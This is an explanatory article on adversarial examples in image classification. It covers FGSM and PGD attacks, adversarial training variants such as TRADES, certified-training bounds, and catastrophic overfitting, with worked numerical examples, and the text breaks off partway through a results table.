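# Adversarial training against small input perturbations, and certified training with relaxation bounds

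## What is an imperceptible perturbation, and what would robustness to it mean?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-studied case is image classification, where a model assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list and the alteration can be too faint for a person to see. Two families of training methods aim to make classifiers robust to such changes. Adversarial training generates attacks against the network as it learns and trains it to classify the altered pictures correctly. Further attacks can measure the resulting robustness but cannot prove it. Certified training uses mathematical bounds on the network's possible outputs for a whole set of nearby pictures. These bounds make a proof of robustness possible, but the trained network usually makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

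### Scores, margins and gradients

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of colour photographs in ten classes, has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each picture is a point x with 3,072 coordinates, usually between 0 and 1. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. For each rival class j, the logit difference dⱼ is the logit of the true class minus the logit of j. The margin is the smallest of these differences, and the prediction is correct exactly when the margin is positive.

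Training needs a smoother measure of error than right or wrong. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which one can write entirely in terms of the logit differences:

L = log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ))

The sum runs over the rival classes. If the true class scores far above all of them, every term is tiny and the loss is close to zero. If a rival scores at least as high as the true class, its term is at least 1 and the loss is at least log 2, about 0.69. A loss below log 2 therefore guarantees a correct prediction, but a correct prediction can still have a higher loss if several rivals score close behind the true class.

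A training algorithm uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Backpropagation also gives the gradient with respect to the input. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gradient consists of 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value increases. An attacker who knows the network can use this gradient to change the image instead of the weights.

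### The discovery, and an explanation from linearity

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the phenomenon and coined the term "adversarial examples". For a given picture and wrong class, they looked for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that would make the network choose that class while all pixel values stayed between 0 and 1. Because this is hard to solve exactly, they approximated it with a standard gradient-based optimiser, which traded off the size of the change against the loss for the wrong class. They found a nearly invisible change that caused a misclassification for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled a random selection of altered photographs "ostrich".

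Random noise of the same size does much less harm than targeted changes. On MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, targeted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the attacked network's accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Changes made to fool one small network also fooled a second network of a different size 20.3% of the time, while changes made for the second fooled the first 6.6% of the time. Larger random noise fooled neither network.

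*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Early speculation had blamed their extreme nonlinearity, and Szegedy and colleagues had pictured adversarial examples as rare pockets in the input space. The paper's argument starts from a model with no hidden layers, whose score is the dot product w·x of a weight vector and the image. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If each pixel value can change by at most ε, the most damaging η changes every value by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Each value then contributes ε times the absolute value of its weight, so the score changes by ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average absolute weight.

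For a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 pixel values, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255 (eight steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary digital image), the score moves by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the score is the logit difference of a two-class model and the original margin was 0.9, the probability of the right class falls from 71% to 48%, and the model's answer becomes wrong. If each pixel value had instead moved by 8/255 in a random direction, the contributions would mostly have cancelled, leaving a typical shift of about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. This is why noise had little effect in the MNIST experiment. The number of pixels matters because the limit on each pixel stays fixed while the sum grows with n, provided that the weights do not shrink in proportion.

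A deep network is not linear, but many of its usual components are piecewise linear, and designers choose them because they are easy to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore used the input gradient in place of the weights and moved every pixel value by ε according to the gradient's sign. This gives the exact worst case for a linear model but only a guess at it for a deep network. The guess worked well on MNIST with ε = 0.25, where a network with hidden layers misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

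Goodfellow and colleagues also used linearity to explain why the same changes fool different networks. Networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, they argued, so the same direction hurts them all. On digits that both a deep network and a plain linear classifier got wrong, the linear classifier picked the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time. In the same comparison, a decidedly nonlinear model agreed with the deep network only 54.3% of the time. This is decent evidence that linearity explains much of the effect, though they did not claim it explains all of it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, later found successful perturbations that point against the gradient at the original picture, which a purely linear account cannot explain. The linear approximation is best when ε is small.

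### Balls, norms and the usual radii

A network's robustness is defined relative to a set of allowed changes to its input. The standard choice is a perturbation ball of radius ε, which contains all inputs within distance ε of the original. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance between two images is the largest change in any single pixel value, so every value can change by up to ε at once. Under the ℓ2 norm, the distance is the Euclidean length of the change, so a larger change to one pixel value leaves less room for changes to the others. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 allows one pixel value to move by half its range, or all 3,072 to move by about 2.3 steps on the 256-level scale. For the linear model above, the worst shift within this ℓ2 ball is ε times the Euclidean length of w, or about 0.28.

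*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, set fixed radii for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Research on certified training mostly uses the ℓ∞ norm, with two radii each for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

| Collection | Norm | Usual radius | Largest change per pixel value, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.1 and 0.3 | 25.5 and 76.5 |
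| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 2/255 and 8/255 | 2 and 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | 127.5, if only one value changes |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 4 |

Goodfellow and colleagues justified the ℓ∞ norm by the limited precision of images. An 8-bit image discards differences finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to a change smaller than that in every pixel. All the radii in the table are larger. Croce and colleagues describe a looser criterion, that the true label should stay the same within the ball. By this criterion, a radius as large as 0.3 can make sense on MNIST, where a pixel is roughly either ink or no ink and people can still read the altered digit, although they can certainly see the alteration. The radius still has an upper limit because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an adversary who may change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a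 uniform grey.

The ball is only a stand-in for "imperceptible". Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defends it only as a way to make the adversary's power explicit and reproducible. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that attacks at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors spot the altered images almost every time.

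### Three accuracies

A classifier is robust at a picture x if it gives the true label at every point of the ball around x, that is, if the smallest margin in the ball is positive. The share of test pictures at which this holds is the true robust accuracy. In general, nobody can compute it for a network of useful size, because the problem is NP-hard and the running time of exact methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

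Researchers therefore report three other numbers. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unperturbed test pictures that the network classifies correctly. *Accuracy under attack* is the share it still classifies correctly after a named attack has searched the ball for a mistake. *Certified accuracy* is the share it classifies correctly and for which a program called a verifier has proved that no point in the ball changes the answer. The verifier must be sound, meaning it never labels a non-robust picture robust. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes the usual practice of measuring certified accuracy with a complete verifier, one that would settle every case given enough time. Real evaluations set a time limit, and a picture still undecided when time runs out does not count as certified.

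### The objective and its two bounds

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Mądry and colleagues put a worst case inside the average:

min over θ of E [ max over x′ in the ball around x of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here y is the true label of x, and E is the average over pictures and their labels. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, finding the point in the ball where the loss is highest, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation, finding weights that keep the loss low even at that point. The formulation has old roots in robust optimisation, and it is appealing because success would amount to a guarantee. If the worst-case loss at a picture is below log 2, no point in the ball can change the answer. Because the average is over ordinary pictures, the objective only measures stability around typical inputs, not in the rest of the input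 space.

For a deep network the inner maximum is out of reach, for the same reason as the true robust accuracy. One can approach it from below or from above. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write the relation in the form now common in the field:

loss found by an attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from a relaxation

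The left-hand inequality holds because an attack such as PGD, which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the ball, ends at a point in the ball, where the loss cannot exceed the maximum. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, sets out the two steps behind the right-hand inequality. First, a relaxation, which is a simpler set containing every output the network can produce on the ball, gives a lower bound on dⱼ for each rival class. Second, replacing each dⱼ in the loss formula with its bound gives a value at least as high as the loss at any point in the ball, because the cross-entropy loss depends on the logits only through their differences and rises whenever a difference falls. This value can be too pessimistic because the relaxation may contain outputs that no real input produces. It can also be too pessimistic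 because the worst points for different rivals may lie in different parts of the ball, while the formula treats them as if they occurred together.

A two-class example with invented numbers shows how far apart the three losses can be. Suppose an attack lowers the logit difference to 0.8, the true minimum over the ball is 0.3, and a relaxation can only guarantee that the difference stays above −0.4. The three losses are then 0.37, 0.55 and 0.91. The attack fails to change the classification, and the picture is robust because the true worst-case loss of 0.55 is below 0.69. The relaxation does not prove this, because its bound of 0.91 is above 0.69.

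Adversarial training lowers the left-hand loss. Because this is only a lower bound, reducing it guarantees nothing about the true loss, and how well the method works depends on how close the attack comes to the true maximum. The earlier certified methods lowered the right-hand loss, which is an upper bound on the true loss, but this also penalizes the network for outputs it could never produce. Most recent certified methods train on a mixture of the two losses. In general, the mixture is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true loss, so any proof has to come from a verifier that runs after training.

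The same ordering holds for the accuracies, read in the opposite direction:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

A successful attack proves that the network is not robust at a picture, and a proof from a sound verifier establishes that it is. If the attack fails or the verifier finds no proof, the network may or may not be robust there. The network is therefore robust at every certified picture, and every picture where it is robust survives every attack. Comparing certified pictures with those that survive an attack only makes sense for the same network, test pictures and ball.

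Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark that compares certified training methods under equal conditions, measured all three accuracies on CIFAR-10 at the ℓ∞ radius 2/255. A network trained on a weighted sum of an attack loss and a relaxation loss reached 78.82% clean accuracy, 67.69% accuracy under attack and 64.41% certified accuracy. Its true robust accuracy lies between the last two figures, because for the remaining 3.28% of pictures there is neither a successful attack nor a proof. With pure adversarial training, the same architecture reached 88.67% on clean pictures and 72.41% under attack. They reported its certified accuracy as approximately zero because the verifier could not certify any of the first ten test pictures within 1,000 seconds each. The true robust accuracy of this second network could therefore be close to 72% or far lower.

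## How does adversarial training work?

The attack in adversarial training has to come close to the worst point in the ball but take little compute, because the trainer runs it on every image in every pass through the data.

### The attacks and the training loop

The cheapest attack is the one Goodfellow and colleagues derived from their linear argument, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

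Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which takes one backpropagation to compute.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and Π is a projection, which moves a point that has left the ball back to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ ball, this means clipping each value. For example, if a pixel value starts at 0.50, ε is 0.03, and the attack pushes it to 0.54, the projection returns it to 0.53.

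Mądry and colleagues start PGD at a random point in the ball. Their training loop is short:

```
for each batch of pictures x with labels y:
    x' = x + uniform random noise between -ε and ε
    repeat K times:
        g  = gradient of L(θ, x', y) with respect to x'
        x' = x' + α * sign(g)
        x' = clip x' to [x - ε, x + ε], then to [0, 1]
    θ = θ - η * (average gradient of L(θ, x', y) with respect to θ)
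```

The learning rate is η. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, they used K = 40 steps of size 0.01. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, they used 7 steps of size 2/255. In both cases the steps add up to more than ε, so an attack that starts at the original picture can reach any part of the ball's boundary and still have steps left to change direction. They ran the attack only once per picture in each pass through the data, since the next pass would use a new random start.

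### One update by hand

A linear model with two inputs gives an example that can be worked by hand. Its score is w·x with weights w = (2, −1), and the input is x = (0.5, 0.5) with label +1 and ε = 0.1. Labels are either +1 or −1, and the margin is the label times the score, which here is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−margin)), which is cross-entropy for two classes.

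To lower the score, the attacker decreases the first value, whose weight is positive, and increases the second, whose weight is negative. FGSM therefore moves the input to (0.4, 0.6), where the margin is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. No point in the ball has a smaller margin, because the attacker can lower a linear score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) uses the same closed form for other balls, with a different norm of the weights for each.

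The trainer then updates the weights with a gradient step at either the clean input or the perturbed one. With a learning rate of 1, this step adds s times that input to the weights, where s = 1/(1 + exp(margin)) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label.

| | Step at clean input (0.5, 0.5) | Step at perturbed input (0.4, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| s | 0.378 | 0.450 |
| New weights | (2.189, −0.811) | (2.180, −0.730) |
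| New clean margin | 0.689 | 0.725 |
| New sum of absolute weights | 3.000 | 2.910 |
| New worst-case margin | 0.389 | 0.434 |

Both steps raise the worst-case margin, but the one at the perturbed input raises it by about 0.045 more. Roughly four fifths of this advantage comes from its larger size, since the loss is steeper where the margin is smaller. The rest comes from its direction, which shrinks the sum of the absolute weights that the attacker exploits, while the clean step leaves that sum at 3.

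### Why a network needs several attack steps

For a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so one step finds the corner of the ball where the loss is highest. In a network with ReLU units, the gradient changes whenever a unit switches on or off, so a gradient taken at the original image can be badly wrong a short distance away.

Suppose that only one pixel value x can change, that it starts at 0.5 with ε = 0.1, and that the margin of a tiny network is

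0.12 − 4(x − 0.5) + 10 · max(0, x − 0.55)

At x = 0.5 the margin is 0.12 and falls as x rises, so FGSM jumps to 0.6. But the ReLU switches on at 0.55 and the margin then rises, reaching 0.22 at 0.6, which is higher than at the start. PGD with steps of 0.02 reaches 0.52, where the margin is 0.04, and then 0.54, where it is −0.04 and the network misclassifies the input. Further steps alternate between 0.56 and 0.54, on either side of the worst point at 0.55.

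Real networks show a similar difference. Mądry and colleagues attacked a large CIFAR-10 network trained only on clean pictures. The network classified 32.7% of the test pictures correctly under FGSM, but only 4.1% under 7-step PGD and 3.5% under 20-step PGD.

### Danskin's theorem

The last line of the training loop treats the attacked picture as if it were a fixed training example. Yet the worst point depends on the weights, and once the weights change, the attacker might choose a different one. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s, says when the trainer can ignore this. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss at one picture, the maximum of L(θ, x′, y) over the ball. If the gradient of L with respect to the weights exists and varies continuously, and a single point x* attains the maximum, then

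∇φ(θ) = ∇θL(θ, x*, y)

Roughly, when the weights change slightly, the worst point either does not move or moves so little that the effect on the loss is negligible. The linear example shows the first case. Its worst-case margin is w·x − ε(|w₁| + |w₂|), and the gradient with respect to the weights is (0.5 − 0.1, 0.5 + 0.1) = (0.4, 0.6), the perturbed input.

Networks with ReLU units do not strictly meet the smoothness condition, but Mądry and colleagues argue that training will almost never land on the points where it fails. Ties are a more serious problem, because φ can have a kink when several points share the highest loss. The theorem then gives only the slope of φ in each direction, which is the largest of the slopes at the tied points. Mądry and colleagues concluded that the trainer could still lower the worst-case loss by picking any one of the tied points and stepping against its gradient,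 provided the gradient was not zero.

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this corollary is false. Cevher, a co-author, gives a one-line counterexample in the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let the loss be θδ, with one weight θ and an attacker who chooses δ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is |θ|, and at θ = 0 every δ gives the same loss. If the attacker returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and the trainer lowers θ, which raises the worst-case loss. The corollary's proof shows that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and concludes that it must fall in the opposite direction, but at a kink the loss can rise in both directions.

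In that example, the weight was already at its best value, so no step could lower the worst-case loss. With two weights, the same mistake can raise the worst-case loss even when another step would lower it. Suppose two tied points have weight gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). A small step against the first gradient lowers the loss at the first point but raises it at the second, so the worst-case loss goes up. A small step in the direction (−1, 0) lowers the loss at both. Finding such a direction requires combining gradients from several bad points. Latorre and colleagues proposed a method for this called Danskin's Descent Direction. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes it as approximating the steepest descent direction from a limited set of worst points.

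It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Cevher reports that attacks from different starting points typically end far apart with similar losses. The losses are close but not exactly equal, though an ordinary weight update could still cross a nearby kink. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that their method gained robustness faster early in training and was more stable. But ordinary PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales the signals inside a network. They say that current theory cannot explain why. The error seems to weaken the justification for adversarial training more than it harms the method itself.

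A separate problem is that PGD finds only an approximate worst point. Mądry and colleagues answer that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region, so the theorem applies there and the update makes progress against that attack. This result is much weaker, because the update may not lower the loss at a worse point elsewhere in the ball and may even raise it. In the one-pixel example, training on FGSM's result of 0.6 would use a point the network already classifies correctly. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the weight gradient can be misleading when the attack stops far from the maximum, and notes that people usually stop it early anyway.

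Adversarial training may fail to converge even with a perfect attacker. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) models training as a game in which the attacker and the trainer take turns giving their best response to each other. It proves that this process may not converge even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique equilibrium and the classifier at that equilibrium is robust. The proof does not directly apply to real training, which takes small weight steps instead of full best responses, but the paper also reports non-convergence in experiments.

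### The experiments of 2017

With so little theory to rely on, the case for PGD training rested on experiments. Mądry and colleagues first examined how well PGD finds the perturbation that maximizes the loss. For five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points until the loss stopped rising. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. But the end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the loss dipped along the line between any two of them. The ball seems to contain many separate maxima of nearly the same height, in which case it hardly matters which one the attack finds.

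They also found that robustness needs larger networks, because a boundary that separates whole balls has to be more complicated than one that separates only the points at their centres. On MNIST, a very small network could learn to classify clean digits, but when trained against PGD it gave the same answer for every digit. On CIFAR-10, they compared a standard network with one whose layers were ten times wider, both trained against PGD. The extra width mostly improved clean accuracy, which rose from 79.4% to 87.3%, while accuracy under 20-step PGD rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

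Their best networks gave these results:

| Attack with full access to the network | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as many steps as in training (40 and 7) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD, more steps (100 and 20) | 91.8% | 45.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps and 20 restarts | 89.3% | not reported |

Attacks did less damage when the attacker could not see the network and had to reuse perturbations made for a separately trained copy. The lowest accuracies in those tests were 95.7% on MNIST and 64.2% on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues took the results as a sign that robust networks were within reach, but called the CIFAR-10 figures "still far from satisfactory".

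They also found that the first layer of the MNIST network used only 3 of its 32 filters, each of which compared single pixels with a threshold. This is a sensible defence for digits because it ignores small changes to any pixel well below the threshold. But when they built similar features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test picture.

### Is PGD a universal adversary?

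Because the losses clustered, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses gradients of the loss with respect to the input but no higher derivatives, would find much higher losses than PGD. They therefore called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. If they are right, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every first-order attack. They compared this with cryptography, which also defines security against attackers of limited power.

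Some evidence supports the conjecture. PGD lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 45.8%, while an attack using a different loss function, from Carlini and Wagner, lowered it only to 46.8%. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) attacked their own network with PGD. Increasing the number of steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered its accuracy only from 56.61% to 56.43%.

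But the MNIST results show that a single short run of PGD is not enough. More steps and restarts raised the network's error from 6.8% to 10.7%, so the original attack had missed more than a third of the mistakes the stronger one found. The experiment with 100,000 restarts covered only ten pictures. Mądry and colleagues also acknowledged that PGD could miss isolated points with much higher losses.

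The choice of loss is another weakness. PGD usually maximises cross-entropy, but the point with the highest cross-entropy can be classified correctly even when the ball contains a mistake. Suppose there are ten classes and two points in the ball. At the first point, all nine wrong classes score 0.1 below the true class, so the prediction is correct and the loss is log(1 + 9e^−0.1), about 2.21. At the second, one wrong class scores 1 above the true class and the other eight score 5 below it, so the prediction is wrong but the loss is only about 1.33. An attack that maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first point and misses the mistake. Cevher describes an attack that instead maximises each wrong class's lead over the true class separately and keeps the largest. If it solves these problems exactly, it finds a mistake whenever one exists. This attack also uses only gradients, so whether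 PGD is universal depends on which loss it maximises.

Gradients can also be missing or misleading. If a pixel lies below a threshold like those in the MNIST network, the corresponding unit outputs zero and passes back no gradient, even when a permitted change would take the pixel over the threshold. An attacker can sometimes overcome this by replacing part of the network with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. The RobustBench ranking includes a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy falls from 72.08% under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, to 68.94% under an attack that uses such an approximation. The conjecture also does not cover attackers who use no gradients or who make changes outside the ball used in training.

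### TRADES

In the training loop above, the network never sees a clean picture. Zhang and colleagues designed a loss that gives clean and attacked pictures separate roles. They begin by splitting the robust error, which is 100% minus the true robust accuracy, into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

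L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ in the ball of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities the network gives for x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ and is zero when they are the same. The first term rewards correct answers on clean pictures, and the second penalises any change in these probabilities within the ball. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues proved that a loss of this form is an upper bound on the robust error, and that no tighter bound holds for all data distributions. Their proof does not cover the extension to more classes.

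The attack in TRADES tries to move the network away from its own clean prediction, whether or not that prediction is right. At the clean picture the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero and an attack that started there would never move. TRADES therefore first adds a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001, and on CIFAR-10 then takes 10 PGD steps. Because the second term does not use the label, TRADES can also be used with unlabelled pictures.

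The weight β controls how much clean accuracy the trainer gives up for robustness. On a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network, increasing β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72% and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.53% to 50.64%. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with a line divided into intervals of width ε, with labels that alternate from one interval to the next. A classifier that labels every interval correctly makes no clean errors, but an attacker can always move a point into the next interval. Predicting the same class everywhere leaves the attacker no way to change the answer, but the prediction is right only half the time. Clean accuracy and robustness can therefore conflict when opposite classes lie within ε of each other, which need not be true of photographs.

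TRADES with β = 1 scored 88.64% on clean images and 49.14% under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. With β = 6, TRADES scored 84.92% on clean images and 56.61% under attack. It may work less well on problems with many classes. *THAT* (2021) argues that the divergence then depends mostly on the many classes to which the network gives very low probability.

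### Adversarial weight perturbation

The other main variant deals with the gap in accuracy under attack between training and test pictures. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports that after 200 passes through CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had 84% accuracy under attack on its training pictures but only 43% on test pictures. In ordinary training, the gap in clean accuracy is always below 10 points. For adversarially trained networks, the gap tended to be smaller when the loss was flat around the trained weights, meaning that small changes to the weights did not raise the loss much.

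Adversarial weight perturbation therefore attacks the weights as well as the pictures. It looks for weights that keep the loss low even after an adversary has changed them slightly:

min over θ, max over v, of the average worst-case loss at θ + v

The change v in each layer can be at most a fraction γ of the size of that layer's weights. A relative limit makes sense because multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 doesn't change what a ReLU network computes. A fixed limit would restrict the two equivalent networks differently.

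In each update, PGD first generates adversarial images as usual. One gradient step then changes the weights in the direction that most raises the average loss over the batch. Finally, the trainer computes the weight gradient at these altered weights but applies it to the original ones. The method works with both ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, and the paper reports consistent gains in robustness.

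A flat loss, however, helps only when the network has also learned to resist attacks on its training data. Stopping training early gave the flattest loss and the smallest gap of the methods compared, but not the highest accuracy under attack on test pictures, because the network's accuracy under attack had reached only about 60% on the training pictures.

### What it costs

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass through the network for each batch. PGD training needs another pair of passes for every attack step. Mądry and colleagues use 7 attack steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, so their recipe needs 8 and 41 pairs per batch. Zhang and colleagues say PGD training is usually more than ten times slower than ordinary training. Adversarial weight perturbation adds one pair for its weight step, which raises the total from 11 to 12 with a 10-step attack.

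Training with a single FGSM step saves time because each update needs only two pairs of forward and backward passes, but it may not protect against PGD. When Mądry and colleagues trained their wide CIFAR-10 network this way, it classified 95.1% of test pictures correctly under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

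## How can a network look robust when it is not?

An attack measures robustness well only if it comes close to finding the worst allowed perturbation. If it doesn't, the measured accuracy is too high, and a better attack will lower it. The true accuracy can even be zero, as it was for Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training does not always end this way, as Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in *Fast is better than free* (2020). They started each training attack at a random point in the ball, took one FGSM step from there and clipped the result to the ball. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, they tested the trained networks with 50-step PGD from ten random starts:

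| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original picture | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| 7-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

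Clean accuracy does not reveal which networks failed. The two that collapsed under PGD do about as well on ordinary pictures as the others.

Using a one-step attack and a shorter schedule, Wong and colleagues reached 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes, while Mądry and colleagues' original recipe took almost 83 hours on the same hardware. Most of the saving came from a smaller network, lower numerical precision and a learning rate that rises and then falls. With these changes, PGD training also reached 45% in about 17 minutes, so the one-step attack made training less than three times faster.

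Wong and colleagues named this collapse catastrophic overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a network does well on its training pictures and worse on new ones. Here, accuracy under PGD drops to zero even on the training pictures, because the network has fitted only the one-step perturbations in the ball. Because the drop is sudden, a trainer can detect it by running PGD on a small batch of training pictures, and stop when the accuracy falls. Stopping early partly helped the first network in the table, which reached 38.86% accuracy under PGD and 71.14% on clean pictures.

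### How the loss surface bends

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) followed one such collapse on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23 of 30 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before that, the average loss found by PGD was never more than 5% above the loss found by FGSM, so FGSM's single step had approximated the stronger attack well.

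The one-pixel network used earlier to compare FGSM with PGD shows how training can produce this. Its margin was 0.12 − 4(x − 0.5) + 10 · max(0, x − 0.55), and FGSM jumped from 0.5 to 0.6, skipping the lowest point at 0.55. Any change that raises the margin at 0.6 therefore lowers the training loss. Suppose the trainer raises the coefficient 10 to 20, which makes the bend at 0.55 sharper. The margin at 0.6 goes from 0.22 to 0.72, and the training loss drops from 0.59 to 0.40. The network is no more robust, because the ReLU is still off at 0.55, so the margin there stays at −0.08 and the network still misclassifies that input. The gradient at 0.5 has not changed either, so FGSM keeps jumping to 0.6.

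Andriushchenko and Flammarion define gradient alignment to measure this bending. It is the average cosine of the angle between the input gradient at the picture and that at a random point in the ball. The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the ball, in which case FGSM finds the exact worst point, and near 0 if the gradients point in unrelated directions. In the one-pixel example, the gradient reverses over a quarter of the ball, so the alignment is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. In the CIFAR-10 network, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch of the collapse.

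They found the same pattern in a network with a single layer of four filters, which is small enough to inspect. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise, so tiny random changes switched many ReLU units on. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the pattern to individual filters in deep networks. They proved that a wide one-layer network with random initial weights has an alignment of at least 0.5, which helps explain why FGSM training works well at first.

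A random start helps FGSM training, but it is very unlikely to do so by making the perturbations more varied. Wong and colleagues proposed that explanation because plain FGSM only produces perturbations at the corners of the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested it by forcing PGD's training perturbations into the corners as well. With this restriction, accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training.

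Their explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. After clipping, a typical pixel value moves by about 7/255 instead of 8/255, and the linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over shorter distances. They then trained using FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness, and stopped early. This gave 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% from random starts, while FGSM with the full step gave 36.35%.

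*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the benefit of random starts to recovery from collapse instead. In its experiments, networks trained using FGSM without random starts stayed robust if training switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The two explanations are compatible, since a shorter perturbation could delay the collapse and a random start could also help the network recover from it.

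### Remedies, and their limits at larger radii

Random starts only postpone the problem. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that they delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random starts raised the largest workable radius from 6/255 to 9/255, but that accuracy under PGD was still 0% at 10/255. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, training with random starts had already failed at 8/255. On ImageNet at 6/255, random starts reduced accuracy under PGD to 0.1%, from 20.6% with plain FGSM, though this was a single run.

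Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. They compared accuracy under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs without early stopping:

| Attack used in training | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
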